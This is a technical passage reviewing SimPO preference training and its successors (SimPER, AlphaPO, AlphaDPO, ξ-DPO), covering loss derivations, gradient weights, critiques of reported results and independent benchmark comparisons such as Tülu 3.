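Boughorbel and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B-it with its SimPO version and found no latents unique to either model. All values were between 0.1 and 0.9, and most were between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest that SimPO adjusts how the model uses existing features rather than adding new ones. One would expect this from 100 minutes of training on the model's own responses, though a crosscoder can also miss small changes.

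They then compared each model separately with Gemma-2-9B, which had no instruction training. They identified 113 latents as unique to the original instruction-tuned model and 92 as unique to the SimPO version. Crosscoders can wrongly label a latent as unique to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces this problem to a commonly used training loss. Boughorbel and colleagues used a different loss and an additional check on each latent to reduce such errors.

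Claude 3 Opus read the texts that most strongly activated each latent and described what they had in common. It then helped to sort the latents into 30 categories within seven broader classes. Boughorbel and colleagues compared the share of latents in each category and reported the relative changes, some of which are striking. But the underlying numbers are tiny. The published shares match whole numbers of latents out of 112 for the original model and 89 for the SimPO version:

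| Category or class | Original, of 112 | SimPO, of 89 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Structured output | 8 | 4 | −37.1% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The reported 32.8% increase in safety comes from 19 latents instead of 18, out of a smaller total. The 68.5% fall in hallucination detection comes from one latent instead of four. If those five latents were split between the two groups at random, the SimPO group would get one or none about a quarter of the time. The other changes in the table aren't clearly larger than chance would produce either. The two groups also came from separately trained crosscoders, which could have learned somewhat different latents even from identical models.

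Boughorbel and colleagues conclude that SimPO strengthens safety and instruction-following while weakening the model's ability to check itself. These numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The number of latents in a category also doesn't measure behaviour, so a model with fewer latents labelled "hallucination detection" doesn't necessarily invent more facts. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish a causal link with performance.

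Boughorbel and colleagues applied the same analysis to the DPO version and found a 9% fall in the share of safety latents. This corresponds to 16 latents out of 109, so the apparent contrast with SimPO is about as uncertain. They label their findings preliminary on a conference poster that shows the SimPO and DPO results side by side.

Behavioural tests would settle these questions better. One could count how often each of the three models refuses the same harmful requests, or how often each invents answers to factual questions. Neither the latent analysis nor the benchmark results that Meng and colleagues published for the Gemma-2 models include such tests.

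### Downloads and derived models

The SimPO version attracted far more interest than the DPO version, despite their similar scores. In late August 2026, Meng and colleagues' Hugging Face collection page listed 414 downloads and 173 likes for the SimPO version, compared with 11 downloads and 9 likes for the DPO version. It probably helped that only the SimPO version had a Chatbot Arena ranking.

Most of the likes came early. Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO* page already had 160 in March 2025. Monthly downloads were 1,326 in March 2026, so the August figure suggests use is declining, as expected for a two-year-old model. Other people also packaged the model for Ollama, a program for running language models on personal computers. Ollama's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* showed 1,216 downloads in November 2024, and the count on Ollama had reached about 11,200 by April 2026.

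Developers have also built on the model. In March 2026, Hugging Face listed 195 adapters (small sets of added weights), 24 further fine-tuned models, 37 merges with other models and 34 compressed versions. PromptLayer's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO-rudpo-GGUF* describes a derived model adapted to Russian.

Others also applied the recipe to Gemma-2. Featherless AI's *AALF/gemma-2-27b-it-SimPO-37K-100steps* (2024) reports a win rate of 77.09% on AlpacaEval 2 for a 27-billion-parameter version trained on 37,040 UltraFeedback pairs with ArmoRM's labels. The developer ifable trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model with SimPO, also at a learning rate of 8e-7, and reports that it ranked first on a creative writing benchmark on 10 September 2024.

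In ifable's published SimPO results, the winners' average log-probability on held-out pairs was −2.17 and the losers' was −4.79. The geometric mean of the winners' token probabilities was therefore about 14 times that of the losers, but still only 0.11. Without the values from before training, one can't tell whether SimPO lowered the winners' probabilities or whether they were already low, which is common with creative writing by people.

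Researchers have used SimPO on Gemma-2 as a baseline for newer methods. Wizwand's *Textual understanding on Arena-Hard* lists a June 2025 comparison on Gemma-2-9B-it in which Uni-DPO, a later preference-training method, scored 67.1 and SimPO scored 59.1. The SimPO score matches the one Meng and colleagues published, so the comparison may have reused it. If so, part of the eight-point gap could come from differences in how the two groups ran the benchmark.

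## SimPER and other objectives that drop or adapt the hyperparameters

SimPER removes SimPO's two constants, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, from the loss. Other successors change the shape of the reward or keep a margin but adjust it for each pair.

### The SimPER loss

Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Xiao and colleagues train directly on its inverse, the exponential of SimPO's average log-probability. For one pair, their loss is

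$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = p_l - p_w, \qquad p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the inverse perplexities of the winner and the loser. In the example pair, with average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −0.9, they are 0.4493 and 0.4066, so the loss is about −0.043. The lowest possible loss is −1, when the policy is certain of every token in the winner and gives the loser no chance at all. The highest is 1, for the reverse.

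SimPER's loss has no sigmoid, so no term in it depends on both responses in a pair. Averaged over a dataset, the loss is the mean inverse perplexity of the losing responses minus that of the winning ones. Shuffling the losing responses among the pairs, each kept with its own prompt, wouldn't change it. SimPER therefore doesn't compare responses the way SimPO does and, like KTO, needs only responses marked as good or bad.

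"Hyperparameter-free" describes only SimPER's loss. Xiao and colleagues still searched over the same four learning rates that Meng and colleagues had tried. That makes four runs for SimPER, compared with 48 for SimPO's full grid.

### Unlikely responses count for less

To compare the gradients, it helps to write both in terms of log-probabilities. The gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of the average log-probability, so for SimPER

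$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\left[\frac{p_w}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{p_l}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

SimPER weights each response by its own inverse perplexity, $p_w$ or $p_l$. SimPO weights both responses by the same factor, $\beta s$, before dividing by length, and this factor depends on how well the policy ranks the pair. The table gives these factors for four pairs, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO.

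| Winner's average | Loser's average | SimPO, both responses | SimPER, winner | SimPER, loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.9 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| −0.8 | −3.0 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| −3.0 | −0.8 | 1.99 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| −3.0 | −3.0 | 1.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Because Adam rescales gradients, what matters is mainly how the numbers compare within a column and between winner and loser.

When the winning response is likely and the losing one is unlikely, SimPO barely changes either probability. SimPER stops lowering the loser's probability but keeps raising the winner's, so it then acts much like SFT on the winning response. This should help keep winners' probabilities from falling, a known problem with SimPO.

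SimPER has a drawback when the winner is the unlikely response. SimPO gives such a pair a large weight and raises the winner as strongly as it lowers the loser, while SimPER lowers the loser nine times as strongly as it raises the winner. A good response in an unfamiliar style, such as one written by a person, would therefore gain probability slowly under SimPER.

Xiao and colleagues explain the advantage differently. They write the loser's part of SimPO's gradient as $\nabla p_l / p_l$ and argue that it becomes very large as $p_l$ approaches zero. But $\nabla p_l$ shrinks in proportion to $p_l$, so the quotient, which is the gradient of the average log-probability, doesn't blow up. However, SimPO does keep pushing down an unlikely loser until the winner leads by enough, while SimPER's push fades as $p_l$ approaches zero.

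The SimPER paper's training curves fit this account. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the winners' log-probabilities fell less under SimPER than under any of the plotted SimPO settings, but the gap between winners and losers widened more. SimPER also left lower perplexities on held-out data, which is unsurprising because its loss is made of perplexities. Its correlation between response length and log-probability was close to SimPO's and well below DPO's.

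### The total variation theorem

Xiao and colleagues support SimPER's loss with a theorem that minimizing it approximately minimizes the total variation distance between the policy and the distribution that the winning responses come from. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. SFT instead minimizes the KL divergence from the winning responses' distribution to the policy.

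Suppose the winning response to a prompt is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. A policy that always answers A has a total variation distance of only 0.1 from this distribution, but the KL divergence is infinite because the policy gives B zero probability. SFT therefore pushes the policy to cover every response in the data, including rare ones, whereas total variation penalizes it only slightly for concentrating on the common ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training needs this concentration.

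The proof supports much less than the theorem claims. It drops the division by length, and it also loses a constant along the way. With the constant restored, the result is an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}, \pi_\theta) \;\le\; 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Lowering an upper bound on the distance doesn't necessarily lower the distance. If the data contains answer A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, a policy that matches it exactly has a distance of zero and a bound of 0.18. Always answering A lowers the bound to 0.1 but raises the distance to 0.1, so minimizing the bound would move the matching policy away from the data.

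The bound is almost uninformative for responses of realistic length. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.8 has a total probability of about $10^{-104}$, so the bound is practically 1, which is the largest value the distance can take. The proof also uses only the fact that the loser's probability can't be negative, so the argument would apply equally to training on winners alone and can't explain why SimPER learns preferences.

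The same arithmetic weakens SimPER's ablation as evidence that length normalization improves answers. SimPER did worse without the normalization, but if Xiao and colleagues simply replaced the average log-probability with the sum, both terms of the loss would be too close to zero for a computer's usual number formats to represent, and long responses would produce no gradient. The results look like those of a model that hardly trained. Its GSM8K scores were 28.7 on Mistral-Base and 44.3 on Llama-3-Base, close to the 28.1 and 46.3 that Meng and colleagues measured before preference training.

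Adding a reference model to SimPER also lowered most scores. On Llama-3-Base, GSM8K fell from 51.0 to 45.2 and TruthfulQA from 62.6 to 50.8, while MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, barely changed.

### SimPER's scores against SimPO

Xiao and colleagues used the same four settings and training data as the original SimPO comparison. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Setting | SimPO, length-controlled | SimPER, length-controlled | SimPO, raw | SimPER, raw |
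|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 21.5 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3-Base | 22.0 | 25.2 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7 | 48.5 | 40.5 | 45.7 |

SimPER leads in every setting, by 0.9 to 5.7 points after length control. Its lead in Mistral-Base is within the standard error of a single score, but its leads in the two Instruct settings are hard to attribute to the choice of prompts. SimPER also had fewer hyperparameter combinations to choose from, so a wider search can't explain its lead.

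The mathematics scores are more striking, because SimPER roughly preserved or improved GSM8K accuracy where SimPO had lowered it. The starting scores come from Meng and colleagues.

| Setting | Starting model | SimPO | SimPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 22.2 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 35.3 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 31.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 50.7 | 68.6 |

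SimPER appears to avoid the trade-off between mathematics and chat scores that came with adding an imitation term to SimPO. Judging by the gradients, this may be because SimPER keeps raising the probability of preferred responses that are already likely, without an extra term that outweighs the preference signal.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Lowering it alone preserved most of Llama-3-Instruct's mathematical ability under SimPO. Xiao and colleagues report the range of rates they searched but not the rate they chose for each model. A comparison at equal learning rates would show how much of the benefit comes from the loss.

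Across ten fixed-answer tests, SimPER's average rank among seven methods was between 1.3 and 2.0, and SimPO's was between 3.3 and 3.8. But average rank can exaggerate small differences. For example, SimPER came first on a set of competition mathematics problems on Mistral-Base with 2.57% correct, against SimPO's 2.49%. Besides GSM8K, SimPER's clearest wins were on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check. It beat the next-best method there by 1.5 to 3.2 points. SimPO did better on TruthfulQA with Llama-3-Instruct, scoring 60.7 to SimPER's 55.7.

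Xiao and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 preferred SimPER's responses over the dataset's chosen responses about 60% of the time, a higher rate than SimPO, DPO or IPO achieved.

One example published by Xiao and colleagues shows that AlpacaEval 2 can favor an answer that leaves out a step. Asked how to make escargot, the SimPER model wrote a longer recipe than the SimPO model did, with a list of equipment and fourteen steps. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the SimPER recipe, and Xiao and colleagues call it better structured, but it omits putting the snails in the shells, a step that SimPO's recipe includes.

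### Reused baselines and an outside reproduction

Xiao and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 scores for SimPO, DPO and the starting models that match those of Meng and colleagues to the last decimal in all four settings. Most of the GSM8K scores match too. Xiao and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but they probably reused the published scores, because new training runs would almost never reproduce so many figures exactly.

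Reusing scores from a careful search isn't unfair in itself, but it means that different groups evaluated SimPER and the competing methods, possibly with different versions of the judge or the software, which could favour either side. Six of the ten fixed-answer tests weren't in the original SimPO comparison, so Xiao and colleagues must have run those themselves, on either the released models or their own models.

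The table of fixed-answer results also contains what looks like a copying error. For Mistral-Instruct, it gives DPO the same scores as SimPO on GSM8K, ARC, TruthfulQA and Winograd. It lists DPO's GSM8K score as 35.25, but Meng and colleagues reported 40.3. With the original figure, SimPER's 40.1 would fall narrowly behind DPO and lose first place on that test. SimPER's GSM8K score for Mistral-Base also differs between the main results (33.0) and the ablation (31.9). These discrepancies don't affect the comparison with SimPO much, but they make the average ranks for Mistral-Instruct unreliable.

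A bigger doubt comes from *ξ-DPO*, which includes a SimPER run on Mistral-Instruct that scored 24.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, far below the 37.8 that Xiao and colleagues reported. In the same evaluation, the starting model scored 19.0 and SimPO 30.2, so SimPER still improved the model but scored below SimPO instead of above it.

*ξ-DPO* takes the low score as evidence that training needs a margin. One run can't establish that, because SimPER lacks a sigmoid as well as a margin. The run also used the learning rate chosen for the other methods and came from a group promoting a competing method. But that rate, 6e-7, is within the range that Xiao and colleagues searched, and a 13.5-point difference is far more than chance would explain. SimPER's lead in this setting needs confirmation from a group that isn't promoting its own method.

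### Changing the shape of the reward

*AlphaPO* connects SimPO and SimPER through one formula. It keeps SimPO's logistic loss and margin but changes the reward to

$$r_\alpha(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - p^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is again the inverse perplexity. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes $\beta \log p$, which is SimPO's reward. With $\alpha = -1$ it becomes $\beta(p - 1)$, so the difference between the rewards is $\beta(p_w - p_l)$. That is SimPER's loss with the sign reversed, except that AlphaPO then puts it through a sigmoid.

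The sigmoid makes little difference if $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no margin, the gradient weight always lies between 0.475 and 0.525, because $p_w - p_l$ lies between -1 and 1. AlphaPO with these settings would train a model almost as SimPER does, so SimPER can be seen as one fixed choice of settings in a larger family.

In general, AlphaPO multiplies the push on each response by $p^{-\alpha}$. The following factors apply on top of SimPO's usual weight:

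| Average log-probability | $\alpha = -1$ | $\alpha = 0$ (SimPO) | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.2 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |

Negative values make training gentler on unlikely responses, and positive values make it harsher. This is meant to control likelihood displacement, the tendency of preference training to lower the winner's probability along with the loser's. The lost probability goes to other responses. This is harmless if they are about as good as the winner, for example because they mean the same thing, but can be damaging if they are worse. *AlphaPO* argues that moderate displacement is useful because it makes outputs more varied.

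On AlpacaEval 2, *AlphaPO* reports a relative improvement of 7% to 10% over SimPO for the Instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which would be three to four points on a SimPO score of 40. On Gemma-2-9B, it was competitive with SimPO. Earlier experiments with f-DPO used the same family of reward shapes without length normalization, and none outperformed ordinary DPO, so *AlphaPO* attributes its gains to combining the reward shape with length normalization. AlphaPO adds a fourth hyperparameter to tune, after the learning rate, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

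Bregman preference optimization leaves the reward alone and replaces the logistic function around it. If $u$ is the number inside SimPO's sigmoid and $R = e^{-u}$, SimPO's loss is $\log(1+R)$. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* derives a whole family of alternatives for DPO, which also extends to other losses with a logistic form. The version it recommends is

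$$\frac{R^{\lambda+1}}{s(\lambda+1)} - \frac{R^{-\lambda}}{s\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ and $s$ are constants to choose. All members of the family have the same ideal solution for DPO, but real training stops short of it, so what matters is how much each pair counts along the way. SimPO's gradient weight never exceeds 1. Here the weight keeps growing as the ranking gets worse, which could help with difficult pairs but also gives mislabelled ones more influence. The method reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 53.7% for SimPO in Meng and colleagues' separate evaluation.

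### A margin for each pair

SimPO demands the same lead from every pair, whether the winner is far better than the loser or barely distinguishable from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, replace the constant with a margin that depends on the pair. Despite its name, AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO, and its $\alpha$ has nothing to do with AlphaPO's. The margin for pair $i$ is

$$\gamma_i = \gamma + \alpha\,\frac{M_i - \mu_M}{\sigma_M}, \qquad M_i = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

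Here $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward, so $M_i$ measures how far training has separated the two responses. The constants $\mu_M$ and $\sigma_M$ are the mean and standard deviation of $M_i$ over the training data. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the margin is 1.2 for a pair one standard deviation above the mean and 0.8 for a pair one standard deviation below. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives SimPO.

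This raises the target for pairs that are separating quickly and lowers it for pairs that are hard to separate. Although the hard pairs are the ones the model has yet to learn, some of them probably have the wrong label, and a lower target limits how much those can harm training.

Training has to treat the margin as a constant at each step, with no gradient passing through it. Otherwise a growing lead would also raise the margin, and whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\sigma_M$, the margin would grow faster than the lead, so training would shrink the lead. This may be why letting the gradient through cut one model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 58.7 to 2.7.

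Wu and colleagues motivate the method by describing SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This isn't quite right. Under such a model, every response has the same average log-probability, so the reference model's contribution is zero and the margin disappears. A positive margin requires a reference model that favours the winning response, like the imaginary one Zhao and colleagues described.

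AlphaDPO beat SimPO in all four settings that Wu and colleagues tried, by 1.0 to 3.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.7 to 3.0 on Arena-Hard. The consistency is encouraging, but each lead is small compared with the differences between research groups' results for the same method. For DPO on Mistral-Instruct, Wu and colleagues reported 20.3 on AlpacaEval 2, while Meng and colleagues reported 26.8.

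The ablations also suggest that the constant part of the margin can matter more than the adaptive part. On Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM's labels, setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the score by 7.5 points, and setting $\alpha$ to zero lowered it by 3.1. On Mistral-Instruct, the adaptive part mattered more, with drops of 0.4 points for $\gamma$ and 2.1 for $\alpha$. Wu and colleagues also tried adjusting the margin by the reference model's own preference between the responses. On Llama-3-Instruct, the score was 56.3 whether they raised or lowered the margin for pairs that the reference model ranked correctly. If both directions help equally, the 0.7-point gain over SimPO probably has little to do with the information in the reference model.

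AlphaDPO brings back the reference model that SimPO removed and adds another setting to tune, $\alpha$. Wu and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ differed between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But besides its higher scores, AlphaDPO has a KL divergence no larger than SimPO's, and its answer quality drops less as the policy moves away from its starting point.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) proposes a more general scheme called γ-PO. It too replaces $\gamma$ with a separate $\gamma_i$ for each pair:

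$$\mathcal{L}_{\gamma\text{-PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma_i)\big]$$

For each batch, the algorithm computes the rewards, then the margins, and then updates the policy. The rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$ can come from SimPO or DPO, so the scheme can be added to either method.

### ξ-DPO and a margin taken from the data

*ξ-DPO*, whose single constant $\xi$ replaces $\beta$ and $\gamma$, measures the winner's lead as a proportion:

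$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi - m)^2$$

The averages $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the same as in SimPO. The method doesn't need $\beta$ because multiplying both averages by it would leave the ratio $m$ unchanged. This ratio always lies between −1 and 1. In the example pair, $m$ is 0.1/1.7, or 0.059, and with a target $\xi$ of 0.35 the loss is about 0.085.

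LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so a pair that has passed its target has hardly any further influence. Without it, the squared loss would pull widely separated responses back together. In a test on Llama-3-Instruct, leaving it out reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score from 57.5 to 21.7, below the starting model's 24.0.

To choose $\xi$, one computes $m$ for every training pair with the starting model and takes a high percentile. *ξ-DPO* recommends the 95th percentile for "low-gap" data and the 99.9th for "high-gap" data. It associates low-gap data with strong reward models that can tell similar responses apart, and high-gap data with weaker ones. For Llama-3-Instruct, the resulting $\xi$ was 0.35 with ArmoRM's labels and 0.90 with PairRM's.

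If the winner's average log-probability stays at −0.8, a target of 0.35 requires the loser's to fall to −1.66, while a target of 0.90 requires it to fall to −15.2, which no sensible text would have. The policy will almost never reach the higher target, so with PairRM's labels the loss effectively has no stopping point.

Choosing the percentile also requires a judgment about the reward model, because the distribution of gaps doesn't reveal which rule to use. At the 95th percentile, the supposedly high-gap Mistral data has a ratio of 0.23, the smallest of the four datasets. The two Llama-3 datasets have nearly identical ratios, 0.33 and 0.35, yet they receive opposite treatment. A wrong judgment can badly hurt performance. Using the 99.9th percentile with ArmoRM's labels lowered the score from 57.5 to 19.2, and the model began to repeat itself. Within the recommended ranges, however, results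 varied by only about a point.

The table compares the methods on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. *ξ-DPO* reports the same SimPO and AlphaDPO scores that Wu and colleagues published earlier.

| Model and labels | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, PairRM | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
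| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beats SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points, about as much as AlphaDPO does, and it needs no reference model. It also raised the winners' rewards during training, whereas the winners' rewards fell under AlphaDPO.

The case against SimPO's own settings is weaker. To show how sensitive results are to $\gamma$, *ξ-DPO* reports that Pythia 2.8B's win rate on low-gap data rose from 3.2% to 49.5% as $\gamma$ fell from 6 to 1, while the same change made little difference on high-gap data. But the low-gap runs used a $\beta$ of 2 and the high-gap runs a $\beta$ of 10, so the required gap $\gamma/\beta$ fell from 3 to 0.5 in the low-gap runs and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the high-gap runs. A required gap of 3 is nearly four times the largest that Meng and colleagues found useful, and it might well have ruined the model on either kind of data.

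*ξ-DPO* also reports a test that used SimPO at its original settings. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which could already turn questions into database queries, on pairs of a correct query and a generated one. The test scored each model by running its queries and checking the results, without a judge. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 68.7% with SimPO and to 69.0% with ξ-DPO.

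## Independent comparisons and use in later training pipelines

Most of the evidence so far comes from SimPO's developers or from researchers promoting a rival method. In tests by groups with less at stake, SimPO's lead over DPO is smaller, and DPO sometimes does better.

### Eight losses under one recipe

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained models with SimPO, DPO and six other losses. Within each experiment, every method used the same starting model, preference pairs and tests. The main experiment closely followed Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base setting, but with Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated it with a smaller Llama model and Mistral 7B, and added a summarization task and a mathematics task. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

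| Model and training pairs | Measure | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Average of six mathematics tests | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | Average of six mathematics tests | 32.8 | 31.5 |

The summarization task was too easy to show differences between the methods, since seven of the eight won more than 90% of their comparisons. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points, a third of the 7.5-point lead that Meng and colleagues reported for Llama-3-Base. The confidence intervals overlap (17.1 to 20.8 for DPO, 19.6 to 23.4 for SimPO). On Mistral 7B, SimPO again had the best Arena-Hard score, 22.3, but IPO had the best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.

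Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. This slightly understates SimPO's results, since it came first on Arena-Hard with both of the larger chat models. But Arena-Hard does not correct for length, so this result is much weaker than the original paper's, where SimPO also led on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings.

Tuning could explain much of the change. Meng and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO, and their smallest $\beta$ for DPO was 0.01. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 18 combinations for DPO and only seven for SimPO, with one learning rate and $\gamma/\beta$ fixed at 0.5. They found that DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 on that model and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below the smallest value Meng and colleagues tried. The original DPO scores may therefore have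 been somewhat too low, although Liu and colleagues' Mistral 7B model got worse when $\beta$ was below 0.01.

### Comparing responses or scoring them separately

The clearest difference in these experiments is between pairwise and pointwise losses, and it has little to do with the average log-probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues call a loss pairwise if it depends on the gap between the winner's score and the loser's, and pointwise if it pushes each score up or down separately. SimPO, DPO, IPO and ORPO are pairwise. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored higher as a group on every chat measure. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, the actual split gave the largest difference, which would happen by chance one time in 70.

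They argue that a pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, whereas a pointwise loss keeps pushing on both scores even when the ranking is already right, which leaves the model less capacity for harder pairs. They found some support for this in experiments with tiny networks. If they are right, the most important feature of SimPO is its pairwise loss, which DPO also has.

SimPER, which they didn't test, doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its loss is the difference between the two responses' scores, but the gradient for each response doesn't depend on the other response.

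The experiments also support leaving out an imitation term, which ORPO normally includes. When Gorbatovski and colleagues started from an SFT model and dropped the term, ORPO scored 24.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.4 when they kept it. Meng and colleagues saw a similar drop when they added an imitation term to SimPO.

SimPO seems to need a reasonable starting model. With only 1% to 5% of the UltraChat data used for SFT, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than the other methods. With about 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score. Meng and colleagues had suggested that staying close to a weak starting model may have little benefit, but this result suggests otherwise. However, each method kept the settings that suited the fully trained SFT model, and SimPO might have done better with new ones.

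### Mathematics without a judge

For mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions and evaluated them on six tests with known answers. SimPO scored 1.3 points lower than DPO at both sizes, and the scores varied by at most 0.4 points between random seeds.

More than half of SimPO's shortfall against DPO at 7 billion parameters comes from GSM8K, where SimPO scored 78.9 and DPO 83.0. At 14 billion, about 70% comes from MinervaMath (18.2 against 23.7), and SimPO matched or slightly outscored DPO on two of the other tests.

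SimPO still improved on the SFT models, raising the six-test average by 6.8 points at the smaller size and 7.5 at the larger. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score rose from 66.8 to 78.9. SimPO had lowered GSM8K scores in all four settings of the original experiments, so the loss does not harm mathematical performance on every dataset. The models in those experiments were trained on general chat responses, which provided little training signal for correct arithmetic.

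SimPO's best $\beta$ at both model sizes was 20, the largest value in the search, and its best learning rate was 3e-7, the smallest, so a wider search might have closed some of the gap. With a $\beta$ of 20, a pair also contributes little to the gradient once the winner has a small lead. For the 14-billion-parameter model, which used a $\gamma/\beta$ of 0.05, a pair's gradient weight is below 0.01 once the winner leads by 0.3 in log-probability per token.

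The same experiments include an independent test of AlphaPO's reward without its margin. This version scored 29.5 on the smaller model and 31.6 on the larger, slightly above SimPO but below DPO.

### The Tülu 3 ablation

Tülu 3 is a family of openly documented models built on Llama 3.1. Before settling on a recipe, its developers tried several losses on an early SFT checkpoint, using UltraFeedback as the training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists every run:

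| Method | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$ | 2 | 5e-7 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, $\gamma/\beta = 0.3$ | 10 | 5e-7 | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
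| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 57.3 |

Two runs with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 54.5 and 55.5. Only length-normalized DPO scored higher than the SFT checkpoint, and both SimPO runs made the model worse.

The average on which SimPO dropped by 2.8 and 3.9 points is a very different measure from the one in the original paper. Tülu 3's final evaluation has twelve parts, including AlpacaEval 2, and most of them test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. If the early average covered the same twelve, a 12-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 would raise it by only one point. SimPO's drops would then mean that it lost at least 34 points in total across the tests, more than it could plausibly have regained in chat. That would fit Meng and colleagues' own results for Llama-3-Base,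 where GSM8K alone fell by 15 points.

The tuning was also uneven. SimPO had two runs, both with published settings, while length-normalized DPO had six, with scores that ranged over more than ten points. The first two rows for length-normalized DPO in the table, 46.8 and 53.4, are no better on the whole than SimPO's. Its score rose with gentler training. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth added 2.7 points, and cutting three passes to one added 3.9. Nobody tried a lower learning rate for SimPO, though its runs already made far fewer updates, with one pass and batches four times as large.

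So the ablation is good evidence that SimPO's published settings didn't transfer to this model, and weaker evidence that SimPO can't match length-normalized DPO.

### Where the results disagree

Ahrabian and colleagues found the opposite order in their search on Phi-3 Medium, where the best SimPO model beat the best length-normalized DPO model 51.1% of the time and lost 46.4%. Their reward model scored open-ended responses, so a loss of mathematical ability wouldn't have shown up.

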